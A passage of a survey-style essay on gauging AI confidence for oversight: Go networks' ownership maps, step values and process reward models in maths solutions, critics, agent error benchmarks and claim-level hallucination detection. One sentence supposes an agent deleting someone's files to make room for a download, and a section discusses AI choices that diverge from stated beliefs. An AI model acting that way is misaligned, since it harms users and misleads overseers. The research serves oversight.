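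Tests on Leela Zero, which has policy and value heads but no ownership head, gave a more exact result about a narrower fact. In a ladder, the attacker chases a few stones diagonally across the board. Each time the defender extends them, the attacker's reply leaves them one move from capture again, until they reach the edge and the attacker takes them. One of the defender's own stones in their path, called a ladder breaker, lets them escape. In a test on 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the attacker's next move a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. The values of a single internal grid, in the first five of the network's 40 blocks, were then copied from the board with the breaker to the board without it. This reproduced 80% of the difference, measured in log probability. The network therefore represented the breaker and used that information, although it was never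 trained to report breakers. But the grid stayed nearly the same when there was no ladder on the board, so it did not represent whether any group would die. The test didn't cover territory, though Wu considers it almost certain that Leela Zero computes something close to it.

One can get an ownership map from Leela Zero without examining its network. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) does this by playing a position out 200 times and averaging the final boards, to check that KataGo's map was not just an artefact of its ownership head. For a point that Black holds in 90% of the games, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points. Such a map shows how the program's games end, but it is not evidence that the network represents ownership, since a program that played at random would also produce one.

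Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained probes on two Go networks, one that imitated human moves and one that learned from self-play. Using 9,524 games with written comments by human reviewers, they tested whether a network's internal activity predicted which Go terms a reviewer would use. For "eye", an enclosed empty space that helps a group live, AUROC was 0.67 in the imitating network and 0.73 in the self-play network. When the probes instead predicted whether patterns such as eyes and walls were actually on the board, according to simple rules, average AUROC was 0.96 and 0.98. Much of the difference is probably because reviewers often leave out what both players already know. A probe trained on comments learns what a person would mention, much as a human simulator learns what a person would conclude. Tomlin and colleagues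 did not probe for ownership, and their method finds correlations without testing whether the networks use the information. Their results make it more plausible that Go networks represent what decides whether groups live, but Wu's pictures are more direct evidence on ownership.

### Two programs with the same map

Suppose two programs, A and B, display identical ownership maps in every position. Both maps were trained on A's games and predict those games accurately. In one position, both maps give a black group a 5% chance of survival, and there is a move worth 15 points elsewhere. A takes the 15 points, but B adds a stone to the group, as it repeatedly does in such positions, and White takes the 15 points and the group dies anyway.

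Accuracy, coherence and uniformity cannot distinguish the programs when judged by their maps, which are the same. Only use can, because A's choices fit its map and B's do not. This doesn't show that B "really believes" the group is alive. B may have a second, more favorable estimate of the group somewhere in its network, or it may be repeating a habit from training without estimating anything. In a less extreme case, B might even be playing well, since strong players sometimes add a stone to a dead group to force a useful reply.

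Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose two tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that help decide whether a prediction counts as a belief. A stated belief should contain all the information about the outcome that the system's choices reveal, and the choices should shift systematically as the belief changes. When they applied the tests to language models making medical diagnoses, the models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, though only a little in the strongest models.

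In Go, a group may survive only because the program defended it, so the first test needs an outcome that the move itself can't change. One could use a deep search to establish whether Black, moving first, can save the group. Suppose the map gives 1,000 groups a 5% chance, Black could save 50 of them, and B defends 200. If 20 of the 50 are among those 200, then 10% of the groups B defends can be saved, against less than 4% of those it ignores, so B's choices contain information that the map lacks. If only 10 are among them, the share is 5% in both sets and the choices add no information. But random moves would give the same result, as Yamin and colleagues point out, so B may not be using the map at all. The second test checks for this. If B defends groups with a 5% chance as often as groups with a 50% chance, its choices do not depend on the map.

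Real systems sometimes behave like B. In three examples from the grid experiment, the language model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. Okcu and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. The reports also came from separate runs, so the model may not have computed that the way was blocked when it chose its move. One of Wu's early networks is a clearer case because its input marked stones caught in a working ladder, yet in some positions it still favored running with them. Wu suspected that the network had learned too little about such positions because it imitated professionals' games, where they rarely occur.

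## The value of each reasoning step

Step values don't add up to anything useful, but the changes between them do. Let V(t) be a solver's step value after step t, and let V(0) be its chance of success before it has written anything. Step t changes the value by V(t) − V(t−1). In the sum of these changes over a solution of T steps, all the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(t)-V(t-1)\big]=V(T)-V(0)$$

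Once the solver has given its answer, V(T) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a solution starts with a value of 0.80 and ends with a wrong answer, its value must therefore fall by a total of 0.80, and the change at each step shows where it fell.

In an invented example, a solver has to find the diagonal of a rectangle with a perimeter of 28 and an area of 45. The sides are 5 and 9, so the diagonal is √106, or about 10.3. The solver writes five steps and makes one mistake.

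| Step | V(t) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (before the solution) | 0.80 | |
| 1. The sides a and b add up to 14. | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| 2. Their product ab is 45. | 0.90 | +0.06 |
| 3. (a + b)² = a² + b² + ab, so a² + b² = 196 − 45 = 151. | 0.08 | −0.82 |
| 4. By Pythagoras, the square of the diagonal is 151. | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| 5. The diagonal is about 12.3. | 0 | −0.03 |

Step 3 should have 2ab instead of ab. The value after it is 0.08 rather than zero because the solver might still try sides of 5 and 9 and notice the mistake. Steps 4 and 5 lower the value only slightly because it was already close to zero.

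A sharp fall suggests an error because V(t−1) is already an average over all the next steps the solver might write, so if the values are exact, the average change is zero. If the solver makes an error at some point 10% of the time, never recovers from it, and otherwise always finishes correctly, the value at that point is 0.90. A correct step raises it by 0.10, while an error lowers it by 0.90. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that most steps barely change the value on a set of competition problems, so a large fall stands out. In an example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), the solver correctly states that sin² x = 0 and then wrongly claims that the only solution is x = 0. The value falls by 0.992 between the two statements.

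The same averaging hides mistakes that the solver nearly always makes. If it makes a fatal mistake at a given step 95% of the time, the value just before that step is at most 0.05, so the mistake can lower the value by no more than 0.05. The step values would show that the solver is likely to fail at this problem, but not which step causes the failure.

How far the value falls also depends on how high it was. Wang and colleagues show that each addition to a solution shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount of evidence:

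$$\ln\frac{V(t)}{1-V(t)}-\ln\frac{V(t-1)}{1-V(t-1)}=\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{step } t\mid \text{success})}{\Pr(\text{step } t\mid \text{failure})}$$

Both probabilities on the right are also conditional on the earlier steps. If the solver is four times as likely to write a step in attempts that fail as in attempts that succeed, the step lowers a value of 0.80 to 0.50 but a value of 0.20 only to 0.06. A second mistake in the same solution is therefore harder to detect than the first.

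### Correct steps, promising steps and useful steps

Researchers use step scores for three targets: whether a step is correct, whether the solution will end correctly, and whether the step made progress. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the term process reward model for a judge of the current step, and call a predictor of the final outcome a value model. Progress is the change in value, V(t) − V(t−1), so it depends on the solver as well as on the step. The rectangle problem includes cases where a step scores well on one of these targets and poorly on another.

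| Step | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The perimeter is 28." | Yes | Unchanged | None |
| "Let θ be the angle between the diagonal and side a." | Yes | Lower, if the solver often gets lost in trigonometry | Negative |
| "a² + b² = 196 − 45", from a solver that checks its work and repairs the step | No | Almost unchanged | None |
| "45 is 5 × 9 and nothing else, so the sides are 5 and 9." | No, since 3 × 15 is also 45 | Close to 1 | Large |

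The case in the last row is common. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check solutions by twelve open language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% on two sets of harder competition problems, and 51.8% on the hardest set. Those models are old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. But a perfect predictor of the final answer would still give such solutions a value near 1 by the end, so the value would not help an overseer who needs the argument to be valid.

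A step's correctness can be defined in more than one way. Step 4 of the rectangle solution applies Pythagoras correctly to a wrong number, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labelling the whole solution up to a given step, so that a solution stays wrong from its first error onwards. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, look for the first fatal error, because proofs written by models often contain harmless notation errors before the flaw that invalidates the proof.

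These conventions affect test results. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to flag the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. During training, the number of flags that were too early by the ProcessBench standard rose from 158 to 379. The paper attributes most of its weak result on that benchmark to the difference in convention, but did not examine the early flags to test this.

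### Where the scores come from

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes a dataset of 800,000 labels that people gave to the steps of 75,000 solutions. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were subtly misleading or technically valid but unhelpful, and the supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. A model trained on the labels then estimated the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each of 500 problems gave the right answer 78.2% of the time. This tests how well the model picks good solutions, and a model could do well on it without finding the exact step where a bad solution fails.

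Human labels of this kind are expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with a language model that completes each partial solution eight times. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. On 160 grade-school steps, hard labels from four completions agreed with human judgement 86% of the time, but more completions made the agreement worse, because a single lucky completion is enough to give a wrong step a positive label. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, that step receives a positive label with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 from four completions and 0.83 from eight.

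The model that completes the text can also fail after a correct step, and *SCAN* (2025) identifies such failures as a main source of wrong labels. According to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, the labels also overrate wrong steps when the model tends to reflect on its work and repair it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, notes that sampling gives an unbiased estimate only for the specified way of continuing the text.

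Despite this noise, the scores can mark a real mistake. *Math-Shepherd* includes a solution to a Hungarian exam question that gives the sum of six terms as 90 + 15d when it should be 108 + 15d. The score from the model trained on sampled completions falls from 0.99 to 0.53 at that step and is 0.38 at the final answer. A model trained only on final answers gave the whole solution 0.84, more than it gave a correct one. Whether the mistaken step is caught also depends on the rule for reading the scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) flags the first step that scores below 0.5, so its rule would have passed the mistaken sum. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) looks at the difference between successive scores, where a fall of 0.46 would stand out.

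A third source is a value network trained alongside the policy. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, developers train a network called the critic to predict V(t) and use its predictions to decide which parts of an answer to encourage. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the usual design as a copy of the language model with a head that outputs a single number. Because the copy has its own trunk, its values don't come from the computation that writes the solution, whereas KataGo's value head shares a trunk with its policy. The critic's training target is also coarse. Every step of a solution has a target of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so all five steps of the rectangle solution would have a target of 0, including the two correct ones. The critic can learn to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones only by seeing many solutions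 that begin similarly and end differently.

Finally, a general language model can act as a judge. It reads the solution, writes a critique and names the first wrong step. Unlike a network that outputs a score in one pass, it can redo a calculation before deciding, and the overseer can check the reasons in its critique. Some researchers add formal proof software. *LeanPRM* takes its training labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and counts a step as wrong if its Lean version fails the check. In one of its examples, a correct step was labelled wrong because the Lean version referred to a theorem in a form that the software didn't accept.

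### How many completions it takes to see a fall

An estimate of V from n independent completions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}$$

When a value of 0.5 is estimated from eight completions, the standard error is about 0.18. A change in value is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.25. A fall near the middle of the scale would have to be larger than about 0.5 to exceed two standard errors.

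To bring two standard errors down to 0.1, one needs

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.25}{n}}=0.1,\qquad\text{so } n=200.$$

That is 200 completions for each step, or about 4,000 for a solution of twenty steps. Even then, a true fall of exactly 0.1 would pass the threshold only half the time. If nothing changes at any step, about 2.3% of steps would still give a false alarm by chance, or nearly one false alarm for every two solutions.

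Large falls take far fewer completions to detect. In the rectangle solution, the value drops from 0.90 to 0.08, and eight completions at each point give a standard error of 0.14 for the difference, so the measured fall would typically be almost six standard errors. A few completions per point can therefore reveal an isolated blunder by a reliable solver, but not a series of doubtful steps that each lower the chance of success a little.

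### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest error in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. It has 3,400 solutions, each with a verdict on which three experts agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of the original solutions on which the experts could not agree, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. If a model finds the earliest error in a fraction a of the flawed solutions and accepts a fraction b of the correct ones, its score is the harmonic mean, F1 = 2ab/(a + b). The score is usually given out of 100, and a model that accepts every solution gets zero.

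Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare the sources of training labels. They also had each trained model choose the best of eight solutions to the same problem.

| Source of the labels | Training examples | Correct answers when choosing among eight | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
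| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders, though the differences in the third column are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight solutions did better than any of the sources, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Choosing such a solution counts as a success in one test, but failing to find its error counts as a failure in the other. On the hardest problems, the model trained on sampled completions found 12% of the errors and accepted 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 30% and 86% for the model trained on human labels. A model trained only on the examples where the judge and the sampled completions agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data, did about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

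Judges that could reason at length did better still. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Zhang and colleagues' largest process reward model later reached 78.3. Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and fairly weak models wrote the solutions, so these scores don't show that the task is close to solved.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. The process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on this test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 and GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker verifiers failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 was much better at detecting whether a solution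 contained any error, with a score of 89.5, than at locating the first one.

Kong and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when the model also had to locate and explain the error in a way that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete account of the error, and an overseer who followed those accounts could have spent time on the wrong step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score under the stricter standard, 65.1, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.9. These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately favoured proofs on which a language model's repeated checks disagreed.

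Repeated checking can reduce missed errors. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained on expert annotations examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks pass. If each check had an independent 40% chance of finding a given flaw, at least one of the eight would find it 98% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejected 3% of valid proofs, the eight together would reject 22% of them. Checks by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real gain is smaller.

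### What trained value networks miss

A critic takes little compute to run, since it gives a value at every step in a single pass, but its values can be poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a critic they had trained with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter language model. They completed each partial solution 256 times to obtain reference values, with a standard error of at most about 0.03. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference for at most about 65% of the steps. Their alternative, VinePPO, replaces the critic with fresh completions (nine by default), and its estimates were within 0.05 for 70% to 90% of the steps.

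The researchers also gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Its errors grew towards the end of solutions. They suspect that it had memorized typical openings and could not handle the more varied later steps.

Explained variance, the usual check of a critic, had not revealed any of this. It measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score in this range by recognizing only how hard a problem is. If a solver succeeds 95% of the time on half the problems and 5% of the time on the rest, a critic that only distinguishes the two groups has an explained variance of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81. Its value never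 changes during a solution, so it contains no information about where an error is.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. They estimated the value at nine points in each solution, with 128 completions per point, and checked whether the critic's prediction rose and fell with it. The directions agreed 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because many true changes are close to zero and sampling noise can reverse their measured direction. But agreement was still only about 51% in a separate comparison limited to changes that were clearer relative to the noise. The measure counts small and large changes equally, so a critic could detect the rare large falls and still score near 50%. This critic missed at least some of them. In the sin² x example, it predicted a rise of 0.036 when the sampled value fell by 0.992.

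In TPPO, the critic instead outputs a contribution to the log-odds at each position and sums these to get the value. Agreement on the clearer changes rose only slightly, to 53.9%, but the larger of the two main language models trained with this critic averaged 8.4 percentage points higher on mathematics tests than with ordinary PPO. A critic can evidently help training even if it locates errors poorly.

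*Trust the Critic More* (2026) makes a stronger case for critics. It uses their predictions in place of final results for many updates, and in 90 training steps it passed the best result that a popular method without a critic reached in 120. Like the gains from TPPO, this is evidence about training, not about finding errors. Other work tries to make the critic's task easier. According to *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a critic must both judge the progress so far and predict the behaviour of a policy that keeps changing, so the paper shows it other attempts at the same problem and their results. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) also gives the critic extra context and reports that the critic then penalizes only the mistake and credits the steps that correct it. This suits training, where developers know the answers, but an overseer often needs help precisely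 because nobody has a verified solution to compare with.

### Agents that act over many steps

Step values are harder to measure for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases. A language model can restart a written solution from any step by rereading the text so far. An agent that has sent an email or placed an order can't undo the action and try the next step 200 times, unless it is working in a copy of the environment that its developers can reset.

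Benchmarks for agents therefore rely on labelled records of past runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), people judge how effective each step of a tool-using agent was. This suits steps such as a needless search, which is neither true nor false. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) includes both single wrong steps placed in otherwise good runs and failures that developed over several steps. A critic could do well on the single errors and still struggle with the longer failures, where a small early misunderstanding may cause trouble only much later. *GPRM* (2026) uses Agent Error Bench, where the task is to find the earliest critical error in runs on simulated household tasks, online shopping and general research questions. A harder version also requires identifying which component of the agent was responsible.

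The word "critical" matters because agents often make mistakes that don't affect the outcome. A shopping agent may open the wrong page and go back, then select the wrong size and pay. An overseer needs to find the step where the agent selected the wrong size. The value should fall at that step, because until then the agent could still have bought the right shirt. But a step can also do harm without lowering the value. For example, deleting someone's files to make room for a download may raise an agent's chance of completing its task.

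## Confidence in each claim

The sentences in a biography or a medical answer usually don't lead up to a final result, so they have no step values. They make factual claims, and an overseer needs to know how likely each claim is to be true. To provide this, a system must divide the answer into claims and then estimate the probability that each is true.

### Dividing an answer

A language model usually splits sentences into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model picks out the verifiable parts of a sentence, adds the context they need, and then splits the result into claims. If the model cannot restore the context, it returns "Cannot be decontextualized" and no claims.

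*CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Einstein's 1905 theory and his 1921 Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" produces a second claim that begins with "He", and nobody can check that claim without knowing who "he" is. The system therefore replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

Other context is harder to restore. Suppose an answer reads, "In early trials the drug halved deaths. Larger trials found no effect." A splitter that extracts "The drug halved deaths" turns an accurate answer into a false claim. But if it keeps every qualification, it produces long claims that can be partly right, which splitting was meant to avoid. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses this conflict between isolating a fact and restoring its context.

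The choice of unit also changes how accurate an answer looks. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded the same answers by claim and by sentence. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, presumably because one wrong claim makes the whole sentence incorrect.

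Some sentences get no confidence number. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real financial requests, extracts only facts that someone could verify and leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. If an agent advises a client to sell a stock, only the facts behind the advice become claims.

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in each claim is to ask for it. This works with any model that can write text, but the answer depends on the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers from two models fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. How the model produces the stated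 number internally is a separate question.

A second source is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. For a claim of n tokens, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* uses the geometric mean:

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\Big)$$

The geometric mean of a claim's token probabilities measures how predictable the wording was, which depends only partly on whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the year, with a probability of 0.2. The geometric mean is 0.84, so the claim looks fairly safe even though the model was guessing the year. Conversely, a well-known fact can get a low score if it is phrased unusually.

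Token probabilities also require the claim to appear at a specific place in the text. An answer might state that a woman founded a firm in 1900 and, three paragraphs later, that she sold it after 31 years. The claim that she sold it in 1931 depends on both passages, and "1931" appears nowhere in the answer. If the model writes the answer again and states the year, the same claim gets a different probability. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for claims in long answers.

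A third method has the model answer the same prompt several times and scores a claim by the fraction of new answers that support it. This measures how consistently the model repeats the claim, so a mistake the model keeps repeating also scores high. Claims that the new answers often omit score low. If only two of ten biographies mention that the subject kept bees, the claim scores 0.2 even if the other eight don't contradict it. Counting only contradictions would avoid this, but Bouchard and colleagues found that counting support worked better for all five of their models on both of their datasets, perhaps because models tend to leave out details they are unsure of.

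They also tried turning each claim into a question and checking whether the model answered it consistently. This did much worse, and one of their examples shows why. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question "What was her profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was she an actor?" reveals the answer.

The fourth method trains a probe on the model's internal activity. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled names, dates, citations and similar items in the original text as supported or not. They did not split the text into claims, because a reworded claim no longer lines up with the tokens of the answer. Their probe gives every token a probability of belonging to an unsupported item, and the item's score is the highest probability among its tokens.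 One token with a high probability is therefore enough to give the whole item a high score, which helps with an item like "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, which found 81% of the planted errors in a test and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probe has nothing to mark in a sentence such as "The drug does not interact with alcohol", where the mistake may be the word "not".

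Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on one model also detected errors in text by other models. The probes may therefore respond to the kinds of statement that models tend to invent, as well as to any doubt particular to the model that wrote the text. *Gaokerena* (2026) similarly adds a small "uncertainty head" that uses a language model's attention patterns and token probabilities to score each claim. Training this head leaves the rest of the model unchanged, unlike training KataGo's ownership head.

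### From the claims to the whole answer

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95. The expected number of errors is 20 × 0.05 = 1 however the claims are related, as with the expected total over the regions of a Go board, but the chance that all 20 claims are right depends on whether errors tend to occur together.

| How the errors occur | Expected errors | Chance that all 20 claims are right | Average errors in a flawed answer |
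|---|---|---|---|
| All claims stand or fall together | 1 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Independently | 1 | 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Always exactly one at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Claims that rest on a shared assumption tend to be right or wrong together. For example, if a model confuses two people with the same name, the birthplace, education and career in its biography may all be wrong. Real answers probably fall between the first two rows.

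*AgenticFinBench* has enough data to check whether errors within an answer are independent. Zhou and colleagues gave 230 requests to 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. An auditing model compared every claim with the agent's records and, if those were inconclusive, with outside sources. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the records did not support it and outside evidence contradicted it. One system, Seed-2.1-pro, averaged 49 claims per answer, and 2.13% of its claims were hallucinated. If the errors were independent, about 65% of answers of that length would contain at least one. The actual figure was 47%, so the errors clustered, although variation in answer length may explain part of the gap.

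The clustering is stronger for unconfirmed claims, which include hallucinated claims and unsupported ones that the auditor could neither confirm nor refute. Depending on the system, the 10% of questions with the most unconfirmed claims accounted for between 38% and 93% of them. The 93% is for GPT-6 Luna, which made only about 58 unconfirmed claims. If these had been scattered at random over 230 answers of equal length, the 23 answers with the most would still have contained about half of them. The rest of the clustering needs another explanation, such as the agent finding little evidence on a few questions.

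*AgenticFinBench* suggests that an overseer could save a lot of work by going straight to the bad answers. But Zhou and colleagues identified those answers after auditing every claim, so an overseer would need a way to recognize them in advance. The benchmark does not test whether the agents' own confidence would identify them.

An answer's length is a poor substitute for a measure of confidence in each claim. Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers of another system, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest, because longer answers made more claims. The share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%, so a claim in a long answer was about as likely to be confirmed as one in a short answer.

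### How well stated confidence identifies errors

Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. The final labels were 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 undecided. Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, and AUROC was 0.884.

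The model's mean confidence of 0.830 on false claims is compatible with good calibration. Over the 88 claims with a verdict, its average confidence was 0.914 and 94% were supported, so it was slightly underconfident overall. It is more useful to an overseer that most of the false claims ranked low in confidence. However, one of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, so an overseer who checked only claims below that level would have missed it.

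Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, since each one determines a fifth of the AUROC. The labels are another weak point. Sonnet 5 at first marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers checked these by hand and overturned 15. They don't describe a similar check of the 83 supported claims, so some of those may be false.

DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 also answered 100 trivia questions. After the marking was corrected and one disputed question removed, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further samples did much worse, at 0.765 and 0.790. All three samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. Correcting the marking mattered because a true answer marked wrong looks just like an overconfident mistake.

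Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite on long answers, where stated confidence did worse than the best method that compared samples. That method reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and topic. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Bouchard and colleagues used ten samples rather than three, which allows much finer scores, and tested older models such as GPT-4o. They also used a language model to compare meanings, whereas Meyer and colleagues matched short answers against lists of accepted names. So neither method is clearly better in general.

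Scores of this quality can still improve an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 true ones. An overseer who checks the lower half instead of deleting it would find the same errors and keep the true claims.

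The numbers are less reliable as probabilities. Few of the methods that Bouchard and colleagues tested had a calibration error below 0.1. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks, where an overseer most needs the numbers, and were underconfident on the easiest tasks.

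Developers can correct average overconfidence by fitting a curve to labelled examples, so that a stated 0.9 might become 0.75. If the curve always rises, the claims stay in the same order, so an overseer would still check the same ones first.

### Training a model to judge its claims

Ordering claims more accurately by confidence requires a model that distinguishes its claims better. The training method in *Think Through Uncertainty* starts with examples in which a model reasons about what it is unsure of, then lists its claims with confidences. An outside checker looks for evidence on each claim, and another language model revises the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.

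The next stage trains the model's confidences on pairs of outputs. Both outputs in a pair contain the same claims, but one has the model's original confidences and the other has corrected ones. The model learns to prefer the corrected version. Because the claims are the same, the model can't improve by writing safer claims.

The last stage rewards accuracy. If $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reward for an answer with N claims is

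$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-0.6)$$

A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This reward does not apply to the tokens that express confidence. When the researchers instead rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the confidences rose above 0.9.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions. The untrained model's confidence came from its token probabilities.

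| Test | Accuracy of claims, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 74.5% → 90.2% | 0.591 → 0.669 |
| Biographies | 45.7% → 65.9% | 0.691 → 0.676 |

On a third set, FactBench, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, and the trained model's claims were 84.4% accurate, compared with 77.1% for a rival method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance but does not train confidence.

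Training improved accuracy a lot but ranking less, and on biographies the trained model ranked its claims slightly worse than the token probabilities did. With an AUROC of about 0.67, many low-confidence claims would still be true, and many false claims would not be among them. The model is small by current standards, and stronger models may learn to do better.

### Checking the claims from outside

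An outside checker can use evidence that the model did not have when it answered. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from four European guidelines.

To find out what this checker had missed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 300 claims the checker had accepted, using the same passages. GPT-5.4 disputed 11. A physician who could not see either verdict reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 (2.2%).

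Disagreement between the judges was therefore a good way to choose which claims to check first, though with only 11 disputed claims, the true error rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 57%. Checking only those claims would have missed most of the errors. If 2.2% of all 289 undisputed claims were wrong, they contained six or seven errors, compared with three among the disputed claims. The second judge was also the same model that wrote the answers, so it may have tended to accept its own mistakes even when given the guidelines.

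The checker's rejections were less reliable than its acceptances. Only 284 of its 606 flags identified real contradictions of the guidelines. Another 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the rest involved other sources or other versions of a guideline. False alarms did harm because the system rewrote whatever the checker flagged. Of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. Even so, only 1.7% of final answers contained such errors.

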